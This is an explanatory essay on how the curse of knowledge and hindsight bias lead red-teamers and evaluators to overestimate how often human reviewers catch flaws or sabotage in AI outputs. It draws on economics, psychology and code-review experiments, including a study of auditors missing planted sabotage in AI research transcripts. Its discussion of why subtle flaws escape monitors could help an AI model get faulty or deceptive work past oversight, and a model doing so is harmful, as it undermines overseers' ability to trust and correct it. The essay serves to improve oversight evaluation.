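# The curse of knowledge in judging how detectable flawed or deceptive AI outputs are

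## What the bias is and how it enters AI evaluation

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how far others know it or will work it out. For example, a designer may find her own menus self-explanatory. Many AI safety plans rely on overseers, which are people or models that check an AI system's output for faults. The bias matters for these plans because whoever judges whether an overseer would catch a fault usually knows about the fault already.

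Suppose a red-teamer, whose job is to hide faults for a blue team to find, wants to know whether human reviewers would notice a mistake in an AI-written program that manages staff holidays. She removes the check that the number of days requested is positive, so an employee who asks for minus five days off gains five days of leave. She then rereads the code, goes straight to the missing check, and writes in her notes that any competent reviewer would see it.

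She may be right, but rereading the code can't tell her, because she knows which line to look at and the reviewer doesn't. What she needs is the blind detection rate: the share of flawed outputs that reviewers catch when they do not know which outputs are flawed. What she has is an informed estimate, a prediction of that rate by someone who knows the flaw. The informed estimate minus the blind detection rate, in percentage points, is the overestimate. If she expects 90 reviewers in 100 to catch the bug and 40 do, she is 50 points too high. (A reviewer who flagged everything would score a perfect detection rate, so a fair test also includes clean controls, outputs without the flaw, and counts the false alarms they set off.)

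Nobody seems to have measured this overestimate directly on AI outputs. The direct measurements come from other material, such as pictures, puzzles and X-rays, and how far they apply to AI is partly a matter of judgment.

### Three neighbouring biases

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it, is the closest relative of the curse of knowledge. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers that feature it and divides it into misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the outcome was inevitable, and believing that one could have foreseen it. Researchers usually measure it either by asking people for a probability before an event and having them try to recall it afterwards, or by telling only one of two groups the outcome and having that group answer as though it had not been told. The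 red-teamer is in much the same position as the informed group, since she has to set aside something she knows, but she is trying to recover a stranger's view rather than her own earlier one.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result. Suppose a company approves low-risk code after a ten-minute review, a sensible policy given its budget, and the review misses a serious bug. A manager who calls the policy foolish because of that one bug shows outcome bias, even if he knows exactly how hard the bug was to see.

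Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. A reviewer who assumes that the model's code is probably fine will read it less carefully, so the blind detection rate falls. The curse of knowledge raises the red-teamer's prediction of that rate. The two biases can occur together, and both widen the gap between the predicted and actual detection rates.

### The 1989 experiment

The term "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) credit it to Robin Hogarth and use it to challenge the standard assumption that the better-informed party to a deal can work out what the less-informed party thinks.

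In the first stage of their experiment, 51 students at the Wharton business school read short reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. The reports gave the earnings up to 1979 and an analyst's comments on the year ahead. A prediction within 10 percent of the actual figure earned a dollar. Two months later, two groups of nine students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added. They traded an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction. To price it correctly, they had to ignore the actual earnings and work out what people without that figure had guessed. They also wrote down their estimates of the average before, between and after two rounds of trading.

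In theory this is easy. Someone who knows everything the other person knows, plus one extra fact, should ignore the extra fact when predicting the other person's forecast. Camerer and colleagues expressed the failure to do so as a weighted average:

informed guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (uninformed prediction)

When w = 0 there is no bias, and when w = 1 the guesser behaves as if everybody knew the answer. In an invented example, the uninformed students predict earnings of $2.00 on average, the company earns $3.00, and a trader guesses that the students' average was $2.40, so w is 0.4.

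Market prices settled between the two extremes, and the data ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1. Another 32 MBA students in Chicago made the same guesses without trading. All earned money for accuracy, and 13 also learned the right answer after each guess, which made no apparent difference. Trading reduced the bias to about half its size among people guessing alone, perhaps because the less biased traders were slightly more active. A further 31 students guessed the first group's average without seeing the 1980 earnings, and their guesses varied around the true average without leaning either way. This ties the error to knowing the 1980 earnings rather than to a general difficulty in guessing what other students think.

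The feedback result is the discouraging one for AI evaluation. A red-teamer rating how detectable her own planted flaws are has no market to correct her, and eight rounds of being told the answer did little to reduce the MBA students' bias. But the group was small and the exercise was short, so this is weak evidence that long practice is useless.

The case of Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, illustrates how the bias might arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. To readers who don't know the 1980 figure, this is one remark among many. To a reader who does, it looks like the key to the report, because $3.37 plus 30 cents is within a cent of that figure, and it is easy to assume that other readers did the same sum. Camerer and colleagues offer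 the case as an illustration and did not test it, but the red-teamer's missing check could easily work the same way, standing out in the code because she knows what follows from it.

### What an evaluator may know

"Knowing about the flaw" can mean several things, and they change what a person sees to very different degrees. An evaluator may have:

- a general warning, that flaws may occur in outputs of this kind
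- a specific warning, that this output contains one
- full knowledge, of what the flaw is and where it is.

Overseers normally work with at most a general warning. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), for instance, people checked a model's answers knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The red-teamer has full knowledge of the flaw. Two experiments on code review give an idea of how large the difference is between a general warning and full knowledge.

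Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked developers to review code containing two planted security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to a log file, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated scrambling method that attackers can break. Of 33 developers who received no special instructions, one (3 percent) found the logging flaw and seven (21 percent) found the use of MD5. Another 41 were told only that the researchers were interested in security problems, and 19 of them (46 percent) found the logging flaw and 25 (61 percent) found the use of MD5. Adding a security checklist to this general warning brought no significant further gain.

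Afterwards the researchers revealed both flaws and asked the participants why they had found or missed them. One developer who had spotted the outdated method without any prompting wrote that it was "very obvious", though 26 of the 33 participants in the same group had missed it. This is only anecdotal evidence, but the remark closely resembles what the red-teamer wrote in her notes.

An earlier experiment comes even closer to her case. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 developers a code change for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, it contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known weakness that lets a user insert database commands through an input field. For the other 66, it lacked a check on a quantity, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. The developers first reviewed the code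 with no hint that the study concerned security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Finally, they showed everyone its type and location.

| | SQL injection (80 developers) | Missing quantity check (66 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found with no hint | 52 | 14 |
| Found after the specific warning | 13 | 7 |
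| Never found | 15 | 45 |

Roughly one developer in five found a bug much like the red-teamer's without help, and two-thirds missed it even after learning that there was something to find. Some of those who missed it had noticed an ordinary bug in the same code and mistaken it for the vulnerability. The warning may have helped less than the table suggests, because developers also got a second look at the code when they were warned, and no comparison group got a second look without the warning.

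Neither experiment asked someone with full knowledge to predict how many developers would succeed, so they provide blind detection rates but no measure of overestimation. They do show that most people can remain far from the answer even after a specific warning. An evaluator who reminds herself that developers won't know there is a bug therefore corrects for only part of her advantage, because she also knows which bug it is.

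### Where this happens in AI evaluation

The bias enters most plainly when someone rates how subtle a flaw is. Red teams need such ratings because a test full of easy flaws would make the blue team look better than it is, and the person best placed to give them is often the one who planted the flaws. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a person's ratings of how easy the flaws would be to catch with human auditors' results. The two correlated only moderately (0.53), and the auditors fully identified 17 percent of the flaws they encountered. The correlation can't show whether the ratings overestimated the auditors, because it would be the same if every rating were a full point too optimistic.

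Hindsight becomes a problem when investigators read an AI agent's transcript after it has done something harmful. They know that the transcript ends badly, and often they know the exact step at which things went wrong, so lines that would have passed for routine now look like warning signs. Roese and Vohs describe the medical equivalent: a physician who has seen an unmistakable tumour on a recent X-ray testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one, which looks fine to the unaided eye. They don't conclude that people should ignore hindsight, which is useful for deciding what to do next but misleading for judging what someone could have known at the time. By that standard, investigators can reasonably use the transcript to build a better monitor, but their sense that the old monitor should have caught the problem deserves little weight.

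The bias can also enter arguments that oversight is good enough. Developers sometimes present these as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. A sentence like "a reviewer would notice if the model did this" is an informed estimate even without a number attached. Its writer may start with only a general sense that things can go wrong. But to check the sentence she imagines an example, and she then judges it with full knowledge of the flaw, as the red-teamer did.

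*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research over to AI agents could produce catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The warning concerns research tasks that are hard to supervise and does not depend on the curse of knowledge. But measured detection rates are likely to be scarce for such tasks, so evaluators would have to rely more on informed guesses.

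### A simple model of the overestimate

*Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) quantifies this bias. In its model, people know that others have different information, but they exaggerate the chance that others share their own. If the true chance that another person has a piece of information is p, a biased person treats it as (1 − r)p + r. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0 her estimate is correct, and at 1 she thinks that everyone knows what she knows.

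In the red-teamer's case the information is what the bug is and where it is. A blind reviewer does not have it, so p = 0, and she behaves as if the reviewer had it with probability r. Let s be the success rate of people who know the flaw and b the blind detection rate. She then expects success at rate s with probability r, and at rate b otherwise:

estimate = (1 − r)b + rs

Subtracting b leaves an overestimate of r(s − b). The red-teamer doesn't have to believe that the reviewer has seen her notes. Madarász also allows a looser reading, in which people exaggerate how much their private information shows in what others can see. This fits a red-teamer who thinks the bug is simply visible in the code.

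Suppose that blind reviewers catch 40 percent of a certain kind of flaw (b = 0.40), that anyone who knows the flaw can always point to it (s = 1), and that r = 0.3. The red-teamer then estimates a detection rate of 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58, which is 18 percentage points too high.

This looks much like the 1989 formula, with r in place of w, but the estimate moves towards something different. For Camerer and colleagues, the informed person's guess moves towards her own belief about the quantity in question. For Madarász, it moves towards what the other person would do with her information, and he argues that the two accounts generally conflict. On his account, projection alone can't push her estimate above s, as long as blind reviewers do no better than s. For example, if even reviewers who know the flaw recognise it as harmful only half the time, then s = 0.5 and the ceiling is one half.

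The model also links overconfidence before the event to unfair blame after it. In Madarász's main example, an evaluator reviews a radiologist's work once later results are in. The evaluator acts as if those results had been available from the start, is too surprised by each miss, and underrates the radiologist on average. An AI developer could make both mistakes with the same overseer, relying on her too heavily and then blaming her for missing what few people would have caught.

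The model does not give a value for r. Madarász allows r to vary from one piece of information to another and does not predict which kinds people project most. *The Biases of Others*, by Madarász, Danz and Wang, reports experimental evidence that people do project their information in this way, but a value measured on one task may not hold for bugs in AI-written code. The 0.3 used here is illustrative, as are the other figures.

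Small errors in the estimate grow when a plan relies on several reviewers. If each of three independent reviewers has a 0.40 chance of catching the flaw, each misses it with probability 0.60, and all three miss it with probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216. The red-teamer, working from 0.58, puts the chance of a single miss at 0.42 and the chance that all three miss at 0.074. Out of 1,000 such flaws she expects about 74 to get through, and 216 do. Keeping s = 1 and r = 0.3 and changing only the blind detection rate gives the following:

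| Blind detection rate | Informed estimate | Overestimate | Chance all three miss | Same chance, from the informed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 27 points | 0.729 | 0.250 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 18 points | 0.216 | 0.074 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 9 points | 0.027 | 0.009 |

For a given r, the overestimate is largest for the flaws that are hardest to see, which are also the ones an overseer is most likely to let through.

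Real reviewers are rarely independent, which usually makes it more likely that they all miss a flaw. They have similar training, use similar tools and tend to miss the same things. In the vacation code, for example, one flaw was far harder than the other for everyone. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy, with a 0.70 chance that any one reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.10. The average chance is still 0.40, but three reviewers now all miss an easy flaw with probability 0.027 and a hard one with probability 0.729, which averages 0.378. That is about five times the red-teamer's 0.074. The curse of knowledge accounts for only part of the difference, and the rest comes from multiplying the three chances as if the reviewers were independent.

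## Predicting who will spot a difference between two pictures

Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, put students in much the same position as the red-teamer. Some students learned the solution to a puzzle, or what differed between two pictures, and then predicted how well others would do without that help. The experiments also tested whether people want the knowledge that makes their predictions worse, a question the 1989 study of company earnings had left open.

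### Guessing how long a puzzle takes

In the first experiment, 14 students had up to ten minutes to solve one of two puzzles, each of which required an insight. Another 99 students saw the same puzzles and predicted how long a randomly chosen solver would need. About half the predictors also received the solution.

Only six of the 14 solvers found the difference. The solvers spent 422 seconds on average, counting the eight who ran out of time at 600 seconds each. Predictors who knew the solution guessed 216 seconds, which was 206 too low. Predictors who did not know it guessed 281 seconds, which was 141 too low, so keeping the solution from them removed only about a third of the error.

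The pay rule gave cautious predictors a reason to guess below their real estimates, because they earned one cent for every second they guessed but nothing if the solver finished sooner. Caution may therefore account for some of the 141 seconds. The difference between the two groups is harder to explain by caution, since both faced the same rule. Because so many solvers failed, the best guess was the full 600 seconds, which would have earned roughly $3.40 on average, but only six of the 99 predictors chose it. The informed predictors earned $1.46 on average and the uninformed $1.77, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07).

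The averages imply that the six successful solvers took about 185 seconds on average, which is close to the informed guess. Perhaps the predictors imagined how long somebody would take to solve the puzzle, without giving enough weight to the chance that the person would never solve it. That chance matters most for AI oversight, because a flaw that nobody finds in time gets through. An anonymous reviewer of the study suggested asking people to predict how many would fail instead, which might bring that possibility to mind, but the experiments did not include that question.

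### Spotting the difference

The second experiment is closer to code review. Sixty-six business students watched three 20-second clips. Each clip alternated between two nearly identical pictures about once a second, with a brief white flash in between. In one pair, a helicopter's shadow was missing from one of the pictures. People often fail to notice even large changes of this kind, an effect psychologists call change blindness, though the missing shadow is obvious once someone points it out.

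Each student searched for the difference in one clip without help. For another clip, the written instructions revealed the difference. For the remaining clip, students could pay 50 cents to open an envelope that revealed it. The order varied. After each clip, they predicted what percentage of classmates who did not know the difference would spot it. They earned $10 for a guess within two percentage points of the truth or $5 for one within five.

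Without help, 13 of the 66 students (20 percent) spotted the difference, and the rate did not differ significantly between clips. Loewenstein and colleagues pooled the predictions across the clips:

| Who made the prediction | Number | Average prediction | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the difference from the instructions | 66 | 58% | 38 points |
| Had no help | 66 | 30% | 10 points |
| Had no help and found it | 13 | 63% | 43 points |
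| Had no help and missed it | 53 | 22% | 2 points |
| Paid to learn the difference | 19 | 55% | 35 points |
| Declined to pay | 47 | 35% | 15 points |

Knowing the difference raised the average prediction by 28 percentage points, even though the students' pay depended on their accuracy. In the projection model, an estimate of 58 percent against a true rate of 20 percent implies an r of about 0.48, well above the illustrative 0.3. This probably overstates projection, because the students without help also overestimated the rate.

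Their overestimate came almost entirely from the 13 who found the difference by themselves. They guessed 63 percent, slightly more than the students who had read the answer. Asking blind reviewers how detectable a flaw is may therefore not avoid the bias. A reviewer who catches the flaw now knows about it, and she may be no better than the red-teamer at judging how easy it was to catch. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the pattern also fits a more general habit of assuming that other people are like oneself. On that explanation, students expected others to succeed or fail as they had.

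The students who had the answer did not have to search for the difference, so they never experienced looking at a clip and finding nothing. The 28 points may reflect that missing experience as well as the knowledge itself. The red-teamer also has the knowledge and lacks the experience, since she can't search for a bug that she planted, but it would be useful to know how much each factor contributes.

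### A card trick with an easy and a hard version

*Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, a later study by Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021), gives a partial answer. They filmed a trick in which a magician shows five cards, asks the viewer to think of one, and then seems to make that card disappear by changing every card. In the subtle version, the suits change but the values and colours stay the same, so the jack of spades becomes the jack of clubs. In the salient version, the cards are red and black at the start and all red at the end.

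Eighty students watched one of the two versions without knowing that the cards would change. Afterwards the researchers showed them the change and asked how many people in ten would notice it. They then described the change in the other version and asked the same question. Another 60 students read about both changes before watching the videos and making their predictions.

| | Subtle change | Salient change |
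|---|---|---|
| Viewers who said they had noticed it | 22.5% | 72.5% |
| Predicted by people who read about it first | 41% | 51% |
| Predicted by viewers who had missed it | 31% | 25% |
| Predicted by viewers who had watched the other version | 37% | 76% |

For the subtle change, people who read about it first overestimated how many others would spot it by about 19 points. Viewers who had missed it overestimated by only about 9 points. By the time they answered, these viewers knew just as well what the change was, but they also knew they had missed it. This suggests that trying to spot a change before learning the answer can remove a good part of the overestimate. The two groups came from different universities and differed in age, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

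But people do not learn how hard a change is to spot by missing it. Viewers who missed the salient change guessed that 25 percent of people would notice it, but 72.5 percent did. They seem to have assumed that their own failure was typical, which gives fairly accurate estimates when most people fail but very poor ones when most succeed. The 22 percent estimate in the earlier experiment may therefore have been nearly perfect largely because the clips chosen were all difficult.

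The predictions in the bottom row were more accurate overall. They came from viewers who had watched one version unprepared and then judged the other from pictures. Whether these viewers had noticed the change in their own version made no significant difference. The students who read about both changes could also compare them, but they predicted a gap of only 10 points when the real gap was 50. Perhaps watching one version unprepared gave the viewers a better feel for the task. If so, an evaluator might judge the detectability of flaws better after reviewing some similar outputs blind. One study of a card trick is weak evidence for that, but the idea would be easy to test.

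The prediction for the salient change also fits poorly with the simple projection model. If everyone who knows about a change can see it, the model never produces an estimate below the true rate, yet people who read about the salient change first underestimated the rate by 21 points. This is probably because people who are unsure of a percentage guess closer to the middle of the scale, which raises their estimates for hard flaws and lowers them for easy ones. They could therefore overestimate how many people spot a hard flaw even without a curse of knowledge.

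Ortega and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because everyone who made a prediction knew what the change was. The picture experiment separates them better, because students who weren't told the answer used the same scale for the same clips and still guessed far lower. Drift may account for some of the 38 points, but it does not explain why the informed students' predictions were so much less accurate than the uninformed students'.

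The students who read about both changes ranked them correctly but misjudged both detection rates by about 20 points. Tests of oversight tend to concentrate on flaws that are hard to see, and for these flaws the curse of knowledge and the drift towards the middle both raise the estimated detection rate.

### Paying for the answer

A manager who wants to know whether reviewers would catch a flaw will naturally ask the person who understands it best. In the puzzle experiment, another 53 students faced a similar choice. Each would earn the same as one randomly chosen predictor, and chose whether that predictor came from the group with the solution or the group without it. On average, they expected informed predictors to earn $3.43 and uninformed ones $2.77. Thirty-three of them (62 percent) chose an informed predictor, which reduced their earnings by about 30 cents on average. A majority of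 that size among 53 people could be chance. Their higher estimates for informed predictors are stronger evidence that they misjudged the value of the solution (p = 0.03).

Loewenstein and colleagues connect this with who should write instruction manuals. They cite a 1999 study by Hinds in which experts on a telephone headset were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long novices would take to learn it.

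Students paid for the answer less often in the picture experiment, but doing so was more costly. Nineteen of the 66 students (29 percent) gave up 50 cents to open the envelope, and none of them earned anything from their predictions, while those who left it sealed earned $1.49 on average. When the clip with the envelope came first, 1 of 21 students opened it, compared with 18 of the 45 who had already worked through at least one other clip. The first group may have wanted to try for themselves, or the others may have decided after a round of guessing that the answer would help. The price may also have made the answer seem worth having.

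The third experiment tested whether feedback would discourage people from paying for informed predictions. Fifty-nine new students chose six times between two piles of predictions from the picture experiment. They could pay 10 cents to draw from the predictions of students who had known the difference, or draw for free from those of students who had not. After each choice, they saw the prediction they had drawn and what it earned. From the third round, they also learned what percentage of people had actually spotted the difference.

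The share of students who chose an informed prediction rose from 22 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second, and was then 32, 34, 27 and 19 percent in the next four. The fall from the third round onwards was statistically significant, so learning the true percentage may have helped. But 19 percent is only slightly below the initial 22 percent, and those students were still paying for worse advice. Students who had often chosen informed predictions tended to keep choosing them, although these predictions earned money only 6 of 101 times, compared with 51 of 253 for the free ones.

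These students made no predictions of their own, so the experiment can't show whether feedback reduces the overestimate. Feedback did not appear to reduce it in the 1989 study. Both experiments were short, but together they suggest that people learn from feedback to distrust an informed person's predictions more easily than informed people learn to improve their own.

The feedback was also clearer than most people ever get. Loewenstein and colleagues contrast it with writing and teaching, where people struggle for years to learn what their audience does not understand. A red-teamer can get equally clear feedback only if someone tests the flaws she planted on blind reviewers and tells her how many they caught. The measured rate can then replace her estimate for those flaws, so the feedback is useful mainly for judging future ones.

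### When people expect others to misjudge them

People whose performance is being judged may realise that others overestimate what they can see. Madarász and colleagues tested this with principals, who commission work, and agents, who carry it out. The principals had information that the agents lacked, and they exaggerated how far the agents should act as if they had it too. The agents anticipated this. *Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2014), an earlier version of the study, bases this finding on the pay schemes the agents chose and their guesses about what the principals believed.

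The agents still expected too little bias. In the model, agents project too, so an agent partly assumes that the principal knows only what the agent knows, and such a principal would have no extra information to project. The agent therefore underestimates the principal's bias, r, by r². If r is 0.3, the agent expects a bias of 0.21. Madarász and colleagues measured degrees of projection and anticipation that closely fitted this relationship.

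If human overseers behave like these agents, they will expect some unfair blame for flaws they miss, and they may protect themselves by flagging more outputs. That would raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. This effect on overseers is an inference, since the experiment didn't measure it, but controls without flaws would reveal it.

### From pictures to AI outputs

A picture with a missing shadow is similar to the vacation code with its missing check. In both cases, everything a viewer needs is on the screen, most people overlook the omission, and anyone who learns the answer can no longer look at the screen as a newcomer would. The cases differ mostly in what the viewer knows and what they have to work out.

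The students in the picture experiment knew that each clip contained exactly one difference, a more specific warning than an overseer usually gets. *Change blindness blindness* reports that people missed more changes when they were not looking for them, especially in complex scenes. Other people who predicted the results expected viewers to miss changes equally often in both conditions. The 20 percent in the picture experiment may therefore be higher than it would be among unsuspecting viewers, and an informed evaluator may not think to lower her estimate when reviewers have no warning.

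The title of that study refers to people's overconfidence that they would notice a change. Levin and colleagues showed in 2000 that most people believe they would notice changes that hardly anyone detects. In two examples from Simons and Ambinder (2005), a stranger replaces one's conversation partner during a brief interruption, and two people in a photograph swap heads while the viewer's eyes are moving. Most people say they would notice, but half of the observers in the experiments did not. People who are asked already know what the change is, so their answers may reflect the curse of knowledge as well as a mistaken belief about how vision works.

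The clips also showed both versions of the picture. A reviewer who reads an AI system's answer normally sees only the flawed version and has to work out what a sound one would look like. Even if she looks in the right place, she may not recognise the fault. For example, she may not notice a missing check for negative numbers unless she thinks of entering one. But a professional reviewer also has training, tools and more than 20 seconds to look. These differences could make the blind detection rate much higher or lower, so we can't assume that the overestimate for AI outputs would also be 38 points.

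The type of flaw probably also matters. Loewenstein and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that need an insight or involve something hard to see, and whose solution looks obvious afterwards. Hoch and Loewenstein found in 1989 that the opposite often happens with trivia questions, where a person who learns a surprising answer realises that few others will know it. Suppose one AI-written report gives the wrong date for an obscure treaty and another contains a subtle error of logic. An evaluator who is surprised to learn the correct date has a good clue that reviewers won't know it either. She gets no such clue from the error of logic, because once she has seen it, it seems like something anyone would notice.

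## Judging what others could see in a blurred photograph

A person can know about a flaw because someone told her about it or because she has seen it. The picture experiment couldn't separate the two, since the students who read about the difference could then find it in the clip. Experiments with blurred photographs separate them, help explain why knowing the answer makes a task look easier, and test a way to reduce the bias in people who already know the answer.

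Harley, Carlsen and Loftus introduced the basic method in 2004. They showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly became clearer, and asked them to name each face as early as they could. Later, with the clear photograph in view, people either tried to pick how blurred the image had been when they recognised the face or predicted how blurred it would be when somebody else did. In both cases they chose images that were too blurred.

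*We Saw It All Along* (Bernstein, Atance and colleagues, 2004) adapted the method for children as young as three. Children and adults named drawings of common objects as the drawings became clearer. For other drawings, they saw the object first and judged when Ernie, who was their own age and had not seen it, would recognise it. On average, they expected Ernie to recognise drawings at 1.9 times the blur at which they had recognised drawings themselves. Adults were less biased than children in that experiment, but a second one found no clear decline with age. *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age* (Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2011) then tested 194 people and found the bias in every age group, about equally strong from age 6 to about 30.

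The bias depends on how hard the image is to read. In *The role of perceptual difficulty in visual hindsight bias for emotional faces* (Burgess and Lien, 2022), students watched a blurred face sharpen, stopped it as soon as they could read its emotion, and later tried to find the same stopping point. They remembered needing less clarity than they actually had when the faces were angry, but not when they were happy, which is easier to read. The bias also appeared for happy faces when the researchers made them harder to read by blending them with neutral ones. This fits the projection model, in which harder tasks produce larger overestimates. The effect was small, at less than one step on a 30-step scale of blur.

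### Seeing the answer and being told it

Most of these experiments compared people's judgments with their own earlier performance. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012) asked people to predict what a separate group had said, a task closer to the red-teamer's problem.

In the first experiment, 97 students acted as performers. They watched blurred photographs that became clearer for between 2 and 26 seconds but stopped short of full clarity, and rated how likely it was that each one showed a person. Half of the photographs did. Three groups of 20 evaluators then watched the same blurred photographs and estimated what proportion of the performers had said that a person was present. One group saw each clear photograph beforehand, another was told in writing whether it showed a person, and the third was given no information. All evaluators could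 earn up to $10 for accuracy.

Suppose exactly half of the performers said "person" for each of two photographs, one with a person in it and one without. An unbiased evaluator would give both photographs the same estimate, but a biased one would go higher for the photograph with a person, because she knows "person" is the right answer there, and lower for the other. Wu and colleagues fitted a line to the estimates for each kind of photograph and used the gap between the lines to measure the bias.

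| What the evaluators knew | Gap |
|---|---|
| Had seen the clear photograph | 0.35 |
| Had read whether it showed a person | 0.18 |
| Knew nothing | 0.08 |

A gap of 0.35 means evaluators who had seen the clear photographs guessed 35 percentage points higher for a photograph with a person than for an equally confusing one without. The gap adds together two errors, so it is not an overestimate of 35 points. If a photograph with a person stands for a flawed output and one without stands for a clean control, the informed evaluator expects reviewers to catch more flaws and raise fewer false alarms than they actually do.

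The gap has a simple meaning in the projection model. Let b be the share of performers who said "person". Anyone who has seen the clear photograph would always say "person" when there is one and never when there isn't, so the model gives these two estimates:

photograph with a person: (1 − r)b + r

photograph without a person: (1 − r)b

The difference is r, the degree of projection, which is about 0.35 for evaluators who had seen the answer and 0.18 for those who had read it. The true values may be lower, since even the evaluators who knew nothing produced a gap of 0.08. Some of them may have recognised the person unaided and assumed that others had too, as the students who found the difference in the clips seem to have done. Subtracting 0.08 leaves 0.27 and 0.10. All four values are below the 0.48 implied by the picture experiment, so the degree of projection varies with the task or how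 researchers measure it.

The written statement, "There is a person in this photograph," resembles the specific warning in the code review experiments, and the clear photograph gives something like full knowledge. Braz and colleagues measured how a warning changes what developers find. In the photograph study, both kinds of knowledge change what evaluators expect others to find, and full knowledge has about twice the effect. A manager who has only heard that a program contains a bug may therefore be a less biased judge than a red-teamer who can see it, though still a biased one. The written statement leaves the evaluator to search for the person, so the manager would probably lose this advantage if the red-teamer told him exactly what the bug was, for example that "line 40 accepts negative numbers."

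Seeing the clear photograph rather than reading the statement changed estimates by 13 points when the photograph contained a person, but by only 4 points when it did not. This difference suggests that the effect may come from seeing where the person is.

### Why the blurred photograph looks easier afterwards

Wu and colleagues discuss two explanations. One is fluency misattribution, in which people mistake why something feels easy. Someone who has seen the clear photograph makes sense of the blurred version quickly, and she attributes the ease to the blurred image rather than to what she already knows.

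The same account explains why being told what is in the photograph has a weaker effect than seeing the clear version. Research going back to the 1960s shows that people looking at a blurred image make wrong guesses about it, and that these guesses make it harder to find the right one. An evaluator who has only read that there is a person in the photograph probably still makes some wrong guesses, such as mistaking a bush or a coat for the person. She therefore experiences some of the performers' difficulty, unlike an evaluator who has seen the clear photograph.

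Evidence that people misread ease also comes from experiments without pictures. Roese and Vohs describe studies in which people listed either two or ten explanations for a past event. People who listed two, which feels easy, found the outcome more foreseeable than people who struggled to list ten, even though ten explanations ought to make a stronger case. The difference vanished when the researchers encouraged people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. This is hard to explain unless people were using the feeling itself as evidence.

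The other explanation is that knowledge directs attention. An evaluator who knows where the person is standing looks there, while the performers search the whole image, so she may never notice the shapes elsewhere that misled them. Pohl, Eisenhauer and Hardt made a similar claim about verbal questions in a theory of memory published in 2003. They proposed that knowing the answer steers people's search through memory towards facts connected with it. The red-teamer who rereads her code and goes straight to the missing check may be both looking at the wrong lines for her purpose and remembering the wrong things about them.

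Wu and colleagues tested the attention account by recording eye movements. They recruited 31 new performers and 19 new evaluators, and showed the evaluators the clear photographs first. For each photograph, they mapped where the two groups looked, calculated how closely the maps matched, and compared that match with the bias the photograph had produced in the first experiment. The answers and the eye movements came from different people, so a link between them could not arise only because each person's gaze follows their own opinion.

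Among photographs with a person, the quarter with the least similar gaze patterns produced more bias than the quarter with the most similar (p = 0.011). The 95 percent confidence interval for the median bias was 0.097 to 0.169 for the least similar quarter and 0.018 to 0.104 for the most similar. Among photographs without a person, the difference wasn't significant and, if anything, went the other way. This fits the idea that knowledge draws the eye to a particular spot, since these photographs have no such spot.

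But this is a correlation across photographs, and the difficulty of the photographs could produce it. If a person is hard to make out, the performers' gaze will wander, and evaluators will also have more room to overestimate. A stronger test has to change what the evaluators look at.

### Showing evaluators where others looked

In the third experiment, 34 evaluators judged half of the photographs in the usual way, having seen the clear versions first. For the other half, moving dots on the blurred image showed where performers had looked. The researchers explained what the dots were but gave no advice on how to use them. A control group of 37 evaluators judged both halves without dots.

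For photographs with a person, the average bias fell from 0.067 to 0.032 among evaluators who saw the dots, and from 0.079 to 0.063 in the control group. These figures are average errors for one kind of photograph rather than gaps between two kinds, so they can be compared with the overestimates in the picture experiment. They are far smaller, at about 7 percentage points compared with 38. One likely reason is that the photographs ranged from easy to hard, while the clips were all hard.

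The dots cut the bias by about half, but the controls also improved, and the difference between the two improvements could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Caltech, where most of the team worked, announced a technique that "successfully reduces" hindsight bias and did not mention this comparison.

The results for accuracy are more convincing. The typical size of an evaluator's errors in either direction (the root-mean-square error) fell by 0.039 with the dots, significantly more than in the control group (p < 0.01). The control group became slightly less biased but not significantly more accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the controls guessed the experiment's purpose and shifted all their estimates to compensate. Such a shift corrects estimates that were too high but makes accurate ones worse. Evaluators who can see where other people looked can lower their estimates only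 for the photographs in which those people's eyes missed the person.

A red-teamer who has read about the curse of knowledge and takes 20 points off every detection estimate would face the same problem. If she plants both easy and hard flaws, her estimates will be too low for the easy ones and perhaps still too high for the hard ones. Her average might be right, but she would be no better at ranking the flaws or predicting which ones will get through.

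The dots did not help significantly with photographs that contained no person, so nothing here suggests that they would improve predictions of false alarms.

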